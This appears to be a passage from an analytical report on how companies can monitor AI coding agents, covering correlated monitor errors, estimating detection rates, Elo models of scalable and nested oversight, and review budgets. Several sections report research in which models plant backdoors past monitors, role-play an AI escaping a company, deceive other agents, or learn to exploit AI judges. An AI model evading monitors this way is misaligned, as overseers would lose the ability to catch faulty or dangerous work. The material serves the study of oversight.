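Instead of having one monitor look longer, the company could add a second. If two monitors each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

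$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates. With $\rho = 0.5$ this is $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 12\%$. Meanwhile, if the company discards any change that either monitor flags, and false alarms are independent, $f$ rises from 5% to $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. Even a free second monitor would then add only 0.05 to the value of each change, compared with 0.53 if misses were independent.

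Correlations of this size are common among language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was $\bar\rho = 0.39$, and a standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes:

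$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2.$$

This number stays below $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$ no matter how many such judges a company adds. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best single member 71.8%.

Some of Kohli's questions are ambiguous, so part of the measured error is reasonable disagreement with the majority. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. By a rougher estimate, ten people were worth four to six votes. This is some reason to pair an AI monitor with a human one, although people also have lapses, which a later section covers.

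Using models from different developers helps only slightly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge claims from five datasets and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. When simple classifiers read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share did not fall. The gain was small because, by the formula above, two monitors with high miss rates will often miss the same fault by chance. Choosing more accurate monitors may therefore help more than choosing more varied ones.

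Judges with different designs can also make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a judge that outputs only probabilities, on 5,003 judgments that people had also made. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Some of this agreement may come from both kinds of judge applying a stricter standard than the human raters, which would count as shared error here.

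Running the same model several times helps even less. When Mahmud took five verdicts from each of three models, each model's five verdicts all agreed on 93–94% of modules, and majority voting did not improve accuracy. The safest approach is to measure how often the chosen monitors miss the same faults rather than multiply their miss rates.

### Measuring $d$ when the truth is costly

Estimating $d$ requires a sample of faults, which is hard to collect when faults are rare. If $d$ is 0.8, the company needs about 250 faulty changes to estimate it to within 5 percentage points. To find that many, experts would have to examine about 2,500 random changes if 10% of changes are faulty, and about 250,000 if 0.1% are.

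*Seeded faults*, which evaluators insert on purpose, avoid this cost. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an OpenAI study, contractors inserted bugs into code and then rated whether AI-written critiques caught them. But inserted bugs can be easier to spot than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 designs. The twelve reviewers together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 that a program had inserted by changing a single operation. Testing with only the inserted bugs would therefore have underestimated the miss rate for real bugs by about a factor of three.

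A list of known bugs avoids artificial faults but is incomplete. A panel of AI judges confirmed as real bugs about 85% of a sample of findings from Paina and colleagues' agents, and a human grader mostly agreed with the panel. But under 9% of the agents' findings matched a bug that maintainers later fixed, so counting the rest as false alarms would make the agents look much less accurate than the panel judged them to be. Known bugs can also bias $d$. Trębacz and colleagues tested OpenAI's reviewer on problems that people had already identified, which may be easier to find than problems that people missed.

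Wrong labels distort both rates. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated an earlier study in which AI reviewers had rejected about 61% of programs labeled correct. With newer reviewers and the original scoring, the figure was 20.3%. Farrag then found that some of the original tests never ran their checks and that many of the programs labeled correct had bugs. With corrected labels, the reviewers had wrongly rejected 5.9%, so most of the apparent false alarms came from labeling errors.

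Expert labels on real work are the best evidence, provided that the experts also check changes the monitor accepted. If they check only flagged changes, they learn how many flags are right but nothing about $d$, a problem called *verification bias*. In the running example, a thousand changes produce 125 flags, 80 of them right, and 875 acceptances, 20 of them wrong. Suppose experts check every flag and a random 100 of the acceptances. If they find two faults among those 100, that scales up to 17.5 across all acceptances, so they should estimate $d = 80/97.5 = 82\%$. If they find five, the estimate falls to 65%. About one such audit in eleven would find none, giving an estimate of 100%. After checking the flags, experts should therefore spend most of their remaining time on accepted changes, perhaps sampling more heavily where the monitor was unsure and correcting for the uneven sampling.

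Once the company knows $d$ and $f$, it can use the monitor to estimate the agent's success rate. If the monitor accepts a share $q$ of changes, then

$$p = \frac{q - (1-d)}{d - f}.$$

In the running example $q = 0.875$, which gives $(0.875 - 0.2)/0.75 = 0.9$, as it should. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this method needs fewer expert labels than auditing the agent directly. Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. Only six of the 56 pairings of judge and judged model saved any labels, even assuming the judge was free to run. The cause was often a small gap between $d$ and $f$, since dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but measuring its error rates well enough would have taken four times as many labels as a direct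 audit.

### One-sided verification

Choosing the best threshold requires $p$, $V$ and $L$, and sometimes nobody can price the loss of good work. When an AI produces thousands of attempted proofs of an open conjecture, almost all are wrong and throwing away a right one could be a disaster. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore set a cap on $f$, the share of valid solutions that the monitor rejects, and make $d$ as high as possible under it. Experts read whatever the monitor accepts, and the number of solutions they read for each valid one they find is

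$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{p(1-f)}.$$

If 1% of solutions are valid and $f = 0.05$, raising $d$ from 38% to 70% cuts this from about 65 to 32.

OSVerify achieved roughly that improvement over a baseline in one of its tests. The baseline asks a model 16 times whether a whole solution is right and counts the votes to reject. OSVerify has two parts. The first divides the solution into smaller and smaller pieces and proposes possible errors in each. The second examines each proposed error 16 times and votes on whether it is real and serious enough to make the solution invalid. OSVerify rejects a solution if any one error gets enough votes. In another version, the second part is trained to tell serious errors from minor or imaginary ones. The table gives the percentage of invalid solutions rejected with caps on $f$ of 0%, 5% and 10%, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

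| Test | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition problems | 0 / 38.4 / 45.5 | 0 / 70.4 / 77.9 | 85.8 / 89.6 / 92.3 |
| Hard2Verify | 60.9 / 69.2 / 75.6 | 83.2 / 84.7 / 84.7 | 82.4 / 83.2 / 83.2 |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 29.5 / 35.9 / 48.8 | 50.4 / 58.0 / 60.8 | 57.8 / 62.3 / 62.7 |

Raising the number of whole-solution votes from 16 to 64 did not close the gap. On the Putnam problems with a 5% cap, the baseline's rejection rate went from 41.4% to 39.7% in a separate run. These tests deliberately used weak models to imitate problems too hard for a monitor. A later section covers the related case of an agent more capable than its monitor.

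The three tests contain only 50, 37 and 35 valid solutions, so a 5% cap lets the monitor reject at most two in the first test and one in each of the others. The labels also needed correcting, because five Hard2Verify solutions that experts had passed as valid were found to have serious flaws.

The thresholds in the table were also chosen using the same solutions they were tested on, which a company couldn't do with future work. In a fairer test on the Putnam problems, the thresholds were set using 100 other valid solutions. To give 90% confidence that at most 5% of valid solutions would be rejected, only one of the 100 was allowed to score above the threshold. Simple voting then couldn't reject anything, because at least two of the 100 had received all 16 votes to reject, and any threshold that rejected some solutions would have rejected those too. Untrained OSVerify still rejected 45 of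 the 58 invalid solutions, along with two of the 50 valid ones.

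## Modelling a monitor weaker than the agent it oversees

A detection probability $d$ applies to one monitor checking one agent. If the company upgrades its coding agent but keeps the same monitor, $d$ may fall, and the company would want to estimate the drop before it switches. Methods for supervising stronger systems with weaker overseers are called *scalable oversight*. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models how the chance of success depends on the abilities of both the overseer and the system.

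### Ratings for monitors and agents

The model treats oversight as a contest that either the monitor or the agent wins. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. A monitor rated $E_M$ beats an agent rated $E_A$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_A - E_M)/400}}.$$

The monitor's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its rating and the agent's. The monitor wins half the time if the ratings are equal, 91% of the time if its rating is 400 points higher, and 9% of the time if its rating is 400 points lower. Each 400 points added to the monitor's rating multiplies its odds of winning by ten.

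Engels and colleagues had many language models play both roles against one another, then chose the ratings that best reproduced the win rates. Each model gets two ratings per game, one as monitor and one as agent, because a model that is good at finding planted faults may be bad at planting them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes more simply that each player has one capability number, and that players with higher numbers are more accurate. A single number can't describe a game in which more capable models are better at detection but not at deception.

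In the running example, suppose the agent plants all its faulty changes on purpose, so that each one is a contest. A detection probability $d$ of 0.8 then corresponds to a 241-point lead for the monitor. If an upgrade adds 100 points to the agent's rating, $d$ falls to 0.69, and the value of reviewing every change falls from 3.35 to 2.70 per change, which is less than the 3 the company would get by not reviewing at all. This calculation assumes that $p$ and $f$ stay the same. The Elo model does not include $f$, since it reduces a monitor's performance to a single win rate.

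### From general ability to skill at one task

Nobody has task-specific ratings for a model that doesn't exist yet. Engels and colleagues therefore predict them from general ability $g$, using a line with a flat stretch at each end:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2. \end{cases}$$

Below $g_1$, a model is too weak to play the game properly, so small improvements in general ability make no difference. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$, each point of general ability adds $\alpha$ points of task ability. Above $g_2$, the model already plays about as well as the game allows. Monitors and agents have separate curves, each with its own slope.

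The measure of general ability is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. In the first test, models wrote programs to play a counting game with a known perfect strategy. Players take turns adding a number from one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The results showed both plateaus and a rising stretch between them, though some weaker models deviated from this pattern.

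### The four test games

The researchers then used four games that resemble oversight more closely. In *Debate*, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker or stronger model judges. In *Mafia*, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player secretly working against them. In *Backdoor Code*, the agent plants a fault in a short program and the monitor audits it. In *Wargames*, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides who won.

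| Game | Monitor's rating as general ability rises | Agent's rating as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat |
| Mafia | Rises, more steeply than the agent's | Rises |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat |

Three of the four patterns are favourable to oversight as models improve. The debate pattern appeared on three sets of questions, but on a fourth set both lines were mostly flat.

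Backdoor Code shows the worrying pattern, but for a less worrying reason. To win, the agent has to write code that passes the program's ordinary tests, fails on an input the agent has chosen, and gets past the monitor. The agent wins with probability $v(1-d)$, where $v$ is the chance that it meets the first two conditions and $d$ is the chance that the monitor then detects the fault. Stronger models had a higher $v$, but their working faults were no more likely to escape detection. The steep line for agents therefore mostly reflects programming ability, and that source of improvement runs out as $v$ approaches 1. Even the strongest agents won only about half of their games against the weakest monitors.

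### Nested oversight

In *nested oversight*, a monitor too weak to oversee an agent directly first oversees a somewhat stronger model. Once trusted, that model oversees a stronger one, and so on up to the target agent. Smaller gaps in strength make each step easier but require more steps, all of which must succeed.

Suppose the target agent is 800 points above the first monitor in general ability and 400 points above it at the task. Suppose also that both slopes are 1, so each point of general ability adds one point at the task in either role. A monitor then has an advantage of $800 - 400 = 400$ points at the task over an agent of equal general ability. Dividing the 800-point gap in general ability into $n$ equal steps puts each agent $800/n$ points above its monitor in general ability, and so $800/n - 400$ points above it at the task.

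For a general gap $\Delta_g$ and a task gap $\Delta_d$, the same reasoning gives a lead of $\Delta_d - \Delta_g + \Delta_g/n$ at every step. If the steps are independent, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(\Delta_d - \Delta_g + \Delta_g/n)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

| Steps | Agent's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
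| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 3 | −133 | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| 4 | −200 | 76.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | −240 | 79.9% | 32.6% |
| 10 | −320 | 86.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | −360 | 88.8% | 9.3% |

Four steps give the best chance of success, and twenty are hardly better than one. No step can succeed more than 91% of the time, however short it is, because a monitor beats an agent of equal ability only that often. Beyond four steps, making each step shorter raises its chance of success too little to offset the added chance of failure from having more steps.

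Nesting works here only because monitors have the advantage at equal ability. If agents had the advantage, the monitor would be more likely to lose than win each intermediate contest, and a single step would be best. The size of the advantage also matters a great deal. If it were 800 points instead of 400, with the same general gap of 800, the best chain would succeed 88% of the time.

Widening the general gap lowers the chance of success even with the best number of steps. With a fixed 400-point advantage, the best step length stays near 200 points. Oversight then succeeds 58% of the time across a gap of 400 points (two steps), 33% across 800 (four steps) and 11% across 1,600 (eight steps). The probability halves with about every 500 points added to the gap, so doubling the gap squares the probability, as doubling a task's length does in Ord's constant-hazard model.

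When the two slopes differ, the steps are no longer equally hard. The last steps are the most dangerous if agents improve faster than monitors, and the first step is the most dangerous if monitors improve faster.

Engels and colleagues applied this method to the lines they had fitted to the four games. For a gap of 400 points in general capability, they estimated success rates of 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames, and lower rates for wider gaps. Mafia and Wargames had low rates despite their favourable slopes, because a steep slope helps a monitor only once its general capability is high enough, and the first monitor starts at the low end.

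The 51.7% figure for Debate is only slightly better than chance, since a judge choosing between two answers at random would be right half the time. The line for debaters is nearly flat, so an intermediate debater is almost as hard to judge as the target. Nesting therefore adds little, and 51.7% is roughly the judge's accuracy in one debate. The Elo formula also has no floor at 50%, so it predicts that a weak enough judge would do worse than guessing.

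### Failure over repeated rounds

The chain in the table counts each contest once, but a deployed agent may have many opportunities. If the monitor fails with probability $\varepsilon$ in each round, and rounds are independent, the chance of no failure in $m$ rounds is $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. With a 1% failure chance, it drops to one half after

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.99} \approx 69 \text{ rounds},$$

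to 37% after 100 rounds and to 0.7% after 500. Keeping the chance of any failure below 10% over 1,000 rounds would require a failure rate of about one in 9,500 per round.

Such rates are hard to reach by improving the monitor alone. A 1% failure rate requires a lead of about 800 Elo points, and each further tenfold reduction requires about 400 more. For comparison, the US limit for nuclear reactors is one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

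Compounding matters most when one failure is irreversible, such as an agent escaping its operator's control. In the running example, the monitor will almost certainly miss at least one of the 100 faulty changes in a thousand, but each miss costs the company 60 and then work continues. The total loss is proportional to the number of misses, and the expected-value calculation already includes it.

Uncertainty about the failure rate also changes the long-run forecast. Suppose the company thinks its monitor is equally likely to have a failure rate of 0% or 2%. The average is still 1%, but the chance of no failure in 500 rounds is 50%, compared with 0.7% if the rate were known to be 1%. The same effect made the hazard seem to fall in a mix of easy and hard tasks. A run of successes is then some evidence that the monitor is good, provided the agent isn't learning from its failed attempts or waiting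 for a better opportunity.

### Testing the assumptions

Later studies have mostly tested parts of this framework instead of repeating its four games with newer models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites the framework's result that oversight gets harder as the capability gap grows, along with evidence that stronger debaters improve an AI judge's accuracy only modestly.

The product formula assumes that steps succeed or fail independently. A chain succeeds only if every step does, so positively correlated outcomes make complete success more likely than the formula implies. If two steps each succeed half the time with a correlation of 0.5, both succeed 37.5% of the time instead of 25%. On a panel of monitors, where one catch is enough, positive correlation makes success less likely.

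A bigger problem is the product formula's definition of success, which assumes that a model that loses one contest can safely oversee the next. Catching a planted fault doesn't make the model that planted it trustworthy. A real chain would also need a way to correct the model and confirm that the correction worked, and the formula has no term for this.

The estimates for the four games assume that the rising lines never level off. If monitors in the worked example stopped improving at the task after 200 points while agents kept improving, the four steps would succeed with probabilities of 76%, 76%, 50% and 24%. The whole chain would then succeed 7% of the time instead of 33%, which is worse than overseeing the target directly. A plateau for agents would make oversight more likely to succeed, and Backdoor Code gives some reason to expect one. The published 10.0% for that game could therefore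 be too low if later models are no better at hiding faults.

Arena ratings partly measure whether people like a chatbot's style. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, with ratings from 1103 for a small Llama model to 1377 for ChatGPT-4o. These ratings span 274 points, so every estimate for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation beyond the pairs tested. Current models are much more capable, and recent findings suggest that they are harder to monitor.

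The capability gap between agent and monitor may matter less than the monitor's quality. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when an AI judge without an answer key accepted their solutions. The models learned to exploit the judges' mistakes. Wang recorded when each judge began accepting half of the wrong answers it would have rejected at the start.

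In two comparisons planned in advance, the better judge held out longer even though it had a smaller advantage over the model. The opposite should have happened if the gap between judge and model determined how long a judge held out. In the first comparison, a judge with six times as many parameters as the model held out for about 26 training steps, while a better judge with only five times as many held out for about 90. Across 12 pairings, better judges also ended up less badly fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 between the judge's initial accuracy and the final damage. The correlation between the gap and the final damage was only −0.30 and could easily be zero.

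Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, so the study provides little evidence about monitors that are clearly weaker. The results don't necessarily contradict the Elo model, because in a game where the monitor's line is steep and the agent's is flat, as in Debate, the monitor's own level matters more than the gap between monitor and agent.

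The effect of the gap also varies by task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model to detect another's errors on three benchmarks. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, detection tended to be better when the checking model had a bigger advantage (correlation 0.63), but there was no clear relationship on the exam questions of MMLU (0.12) or the mathematics problems of GSM8K (−0.22). On MMLU, detection was best when the two models were the same size but from different families.

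An Elo rating treats each player's skill as constant, but training an agent against a monitor can help the agent win more often without making it more capable in general. The best judge in Wang's main experiments initially accepted 16% and 22% of wrong answers from the two models it judged. Late in training it accepted 47% and 54%, while the models' accuracy on new problems stayed flat. A win rate measured before such training would badly overstate how well the judge performs afterwards.

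**Prompted role-play.** The agents in the four games attacked because the researchers told them to, so the ratings measure how well a model attacks when it tries, but not how often it would try. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a game in which one agent knows something dangerous that the others don't, the share of runs in which that agent deceived the others ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The rates varied widely between models from the same developer. If a model attempts sabotage in a share $a$ of rounds and the monitor loses a share $\varepsilon$ of contests, the failure rate per round is $a\varepsilon$. Lowering $a$ from 100% to 6% would reduce the failure rate about seventeenfold. However, a model's behaviour in a game is a poor guide to $a$ when it does real work, so a cautious company would set $a$ to 1.

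### Changing the game

A company can't do much about the agent's general ability, but it can choose a kind of oversight that favours the monitor, for example by making the monitor's job more specific. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine models tried to spot a signal that a 20-line program could detect perfectly. They averaged 60.9%, barely better than guessing. More capable models did not do detectably better, though a test with only nine models could have detected only a large effect. Giving the models the procedure reduced their average shortfall from a perfect score from 39.1 to 16.2 points. Not knowing what to compare was apparently a bigger obstacle than a lack of general ability.

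Another option is to have conventional software do part of the monitoring. *FormalJudge* (2026) has a language model extract simple facts from a record of what an agent did, and a logic solver then checks whether those facts break the rules. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents they examined got larger, but the combined method stayed above 90% accuracy, even when a 7-billion-parameter model examined agents with 72 billion. The method can only work where someone can state the rules precisely, which is easier for "never change the payment records" than for "write good code".

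Monitors can also work out their own answer before looking at the agent's. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) recommends this after finding that AI judges share a tendency to accept plausible wrong answers, which using larger or more varied judges did not remove. This method requires the monitor to solve the problem itself, which a monitor much weaker than the agent often can't do.

Debate may avoid that requirement, since an opposing model can point out the error. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), earlier work found that adding debate only after training helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the paper's own experiments, which used debate during training, the judge remained robust throughout. But in a similar experiment the paper describes, the answers became more accurate while the critic learned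 to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

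## Deciding which actions are worth reviewing

Reviewing a change has four costs. The first two are the reviewer's time and, if the monitor is an AI, its computing. The third is delay, because a change waiting for review does nothing for customers and may hold up other changes. The fourth is the correct work the company throws away after a false alarm. In the running example, $c = 4$ covers the first three costs and $pfV$ covers the fourth.

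A false alarm takes time even if nobody acts on it, because someone has to check it. Trębacz and colleagues therefore want OpenAI's code reviewer to make a comment only if the expected saving exceeds the cost of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm. If a correct comment saves 10, checking any comment costs 1 and a false alarm costs another 2 in lost trust, a comment is worth making when it is more than 25% likely to be right.

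### The review threshold

The same reasoning tells the company whether to review a change at all. A review saves $L$ if the change is faulty and the monitor catches it, and loses $V$ if the change is correct and the monitor flags it. Compared with accepting the change unseen, review therefore pays when

$$(1-p)dL - pfV > c.$$

With the running example's numbers, the condition is $48(1-p) - 0.5p > 4$, or $p < 0.907$. The agent's success rate of 0.90 is just below this threshold, so reviewing everything gains only 0.35 per change.

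Suppose an upgrade raises $p$ from 0.90 to 0.91. Review now costs more than it saves, so the company stops reviewing, and the value per change rises from 3.35 to 3.70. But customers now receive 90 faulty changes in every thousand instead of 20. This is still an improvement if $L = 60$ includes all the harm from a fault, but if it includes only the company's share, the upgrade may leave customers worse off.

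The company can also discard a change without reviewing it, which is worth 0. This becomes the best option when $p$ is below 0.744:

| Success probability | Accept unseen | Review | Discard unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | **8.60** | 5.07 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 3.00 | **3.35** | 0 |
| 0.857 | 0.00 | **2.43** | 0 |
| 0.82 | −2.60 | **1.63** | 0 |
| 0.70 | −11.00 | −0.95 | **0** |

If the company can't tell changes apart, the rule is all or nothing, because whatever is best for one change is best for all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an exception. When later actions build on earlier ones that nobody reviewed, errors spread, and each unreviewed action does more harm the more of them there are. Let $a$ be the share of actions that go unreviewed, $h$ the harm from one such action on its own, and $\beta$ the strength of the spreading. The cost per action is $c(1-a)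 + ha(1+\beta a)$, which is lowest at

$$a^* = \frac{c-h}{2\beta h}$$

if that lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions when $h$ is about a third of the review cost, and almost all of them when $h$ is 80% of it. The model assumes that the chance of review does not affect how the agent behaves, which a later section questions.

### How hard to look

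So far a review has been a fixed package that costs 4 and catches 80% of faults. A reviewer could also take a quicker look. Take the earlier exponential formula with $\alpha = 0.4$, so that effort $s$ catches a share $1 - e^{-0.4s}$ of faults, and let each unit of effort cost 1. A review with $s = 4$ then has the familiar cost and detection probability. Ignoring false alarms, the gain from reviewing a change is

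$$0.1 \times 60 \times (1 - e^{-0.4s}) - s.$$

The reviewer should stop when another unit of effort would save only as much as it costs, which happens when $2.4e^{-0.4s} = 1$, or $s = 2.5\ln 2.4 \approx 2.19$. Stopping there catches 58% of faults and gains 1.31 per change, compared with 0.79 for the full review. The full review gains less because its second half costs as much as the first but finds less than half as many faults.

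In general, if detection is $1 - e^{-\alpha s}$ and effort costs $\theta$ per unit, the best effort is

$$s^* = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{\alpha(1-p)L}{\theta},$$

or zero if the logarithm is negative. In the example, some review is worthwhile for any agent with $p$ below 0.958. A full review, again ignoring false alarms, is worthwhile only below 0.916. Some agents are therefore too good for a full review but not for a quick look.

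With the best effort, faults get through in a share $\theta/(\alpha L)$ of changes, or 4.2%, for any $p$ below 0.958. This is again Lijo's constant defect rate. The other detection formula from earlier can be scaled to $1 - 1/(1+s)$, so that it also gives 80% at $s = 4$. The best effort at $p = 0.90$ is then $\sqrt{6} - 1 \approx 1.45$, which catches 59% of faults and gains 2.10 per change. The share of changes in which faults get through becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/60}$. It falls from 4.1% to 2.9% as $p$ rises from 0.90 to 0.95, so under this formula a better agent does lead to fewer faults in the finished work.

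Choosing the best effort also requires knowing the agent's error rate. Lijo shows that a reviewer who believes the error rate is $m$ times lower than the true rate loses $(m - 1 - \ln m)/\alpha$ per task, provided that some checking still looks worthwhile. Overestimating the error rate therefore loses less than underestimating it by the same factor. In the example, where the agent errs 10% of the time, a reviewer who believes the rate is 5% loses 0.77 per change, while one who believes it is 20% loses 0.48.

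Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on short briefs whose figures came from company filings. When the reviewer was given the true error rate, it switched abruptly from checking nothing to checking everything as the rate rose. When Lijo told it that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. A wrong figure then got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before.

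### Reviewing only the riskier changes

Targeting reviews can help much more than adjusting effort, as it did when the agent asked for review only of its shaky changes. Suppose the company sorts the changes instead, and that half have $p = 0.98$ and half have $p = 0.82$, so the average is still 0.90. Compared with accepting changes unseen, a full review gains 4.23 on a riskier change and loses 3.53 on a safer one. Averaged over all changes, reviewing everything gains 0.35 per change, while reviewing only the riskier half gains 2.1.

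Part of that gain comes from the sorting alone. If the company discarded the riskier half and reviewed nothing, it would still gain an average of 1.3 per change. If it puts a quarter of the changes in the wrong half, the changes it reviews have an average $p$ of 0.86, and the gain falls from 2.1 to about 1.1.

In the table above, reviewing adds most at $p = 0.857$, where accepting and discarding are equally good. A change at 0.70 is riskier, but the company does better to discard it without review, so the riskiest changes are not always the best ones to review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) analyzes the case in which both kinds of mistake cost the same, and the items to review are those with probabilities nearest 50%. In the running example, the best probability for review is much higher because a missed fault costs six times what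 a correct change is worth.

Better risk predictions don't always reduce the cost of decisions. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. If the reviewer is always right, a prediction is worth reviewing when its chance of error is above 1% for a day the program calls safe, or above 33% for a day it calls warm.

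Yu and colleagues trained a second model on six kinds of evidence to predict the program's errors. It ranked days by risk slightly better than the program's own confidence did, but using it cost 0.567 per day, compared with 0.416 for a simple rule based on confidence. The second model had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 examples, and it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. A company that wants to target reviews should therefore check that its risk estimates are accurate near the threshold for review, where errors can change the decision.

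A company should also ask what a reviewer could do about a fault. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) scores cases by how much a reviewer's likely response would improve the decision, instead of by how uncertain the AI is. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, rank AI answers by

$$\frac{\text{risk of error} \times \text{ease of repair} \times \text{impact}}{\text{review cost}}.$$

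The test used 720 answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review 144. Almost all of the 144 answers chosen were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by review value. But only about 43 of those chosen by risk had an error that could be corrected directly from the evidence, compared with about 102 of those chosen by review value.

Park and colleagues planted the errors themselves and decided which types counted as repairable, so the result shows that the two rankings can differ but doesn't measure how much real reviewers would gain. The ranking by review value also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to repair. In an oversight system that can block a bad action, an error can be worth finding even if nobody can fix it.

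### A fixed budget and the price of attention

A company often has a fixed number of reviewers, who may not have time for every change worth reviewing. It should then rank changes by the benefit per hour of reviewing them, and work down the list until the reviewers run out of time. For example, a ten-minute review with a benefit of 2 is a better use of time than an hour-long review with a benefit of 6.

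The value of the last review that fits in the budget gives the implicit price of a reviewer's hour. Suppose the company has 500 changes with $p = 0.82$ and time to review 300 of them. Because it discards the rest, one more review would gain 1.63 after the usual cost of 4, so the company should be willing to pay up to 5.63 for it. If a review takes half an hour, an extra hour of reviewing is worth about 11.3, although the company pays only 8 for it. Once reviewers can handle all 500, another hour is worth nothing, because the remaining changes are too safe to be worth reviewing.

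Yu and colleagues prove that if the gain from one review doesn't depend on which others take place, returns to a larger budget always diminish. If reviews differ in length, choosing the best set for the available hours is harder. This is known as the knapsack problem, and ranking reviews by gain per hour gives only an approximate solution.

When drafts wait in a queue, every extra minute a reviewer spends on one delays all the drafts behind it. In a standard model with random arrivals, the average wait is proportional to $\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of time the reviewers are busy. Going from 80% busy to 95% busy makes waits almost five times as long. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes this delay in the price of effort $\theta$. Its formula for the best effort is the same as the one above, except that $\theta$ now depends on how busy the reviewers are. In the running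 example, raising $\theta$ from 1 to 2 cuts the best effort from 2.19 to 0.46 and doubles the share of faults that get through.

When Bartolucci and Vivo made risky drafts more common in a worked example, the queue grew and $\theta$ tripled. A draft then needed an error risk of 33%, up from 11%, to be worth checking, so reviewers skipped more drafts just when more of them were bad. That is the efficient response when reviewer capacity is fixed, so the example is a good argument for adding capacity before a busy period.

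Overload can also make reviews worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get less time per application after a promotion. Because of the shorter time, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. A later section covers the separate problem of reviewers whose interests differ from their employer's.

If a reviewer tires, reviewing more actions can reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain number of reviews, after which each further review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. On a test set of 125 actions, with a capacity of 50 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the most suspicious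 72% of actions let 22% of them through. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and didn't test it on people, so the exact percentages mean little. But if each review makes the next less reliable, the gains from different reviews are not independent, and the ranking rule recommends too many reviews.

### A cheap AI check, a person, or neither

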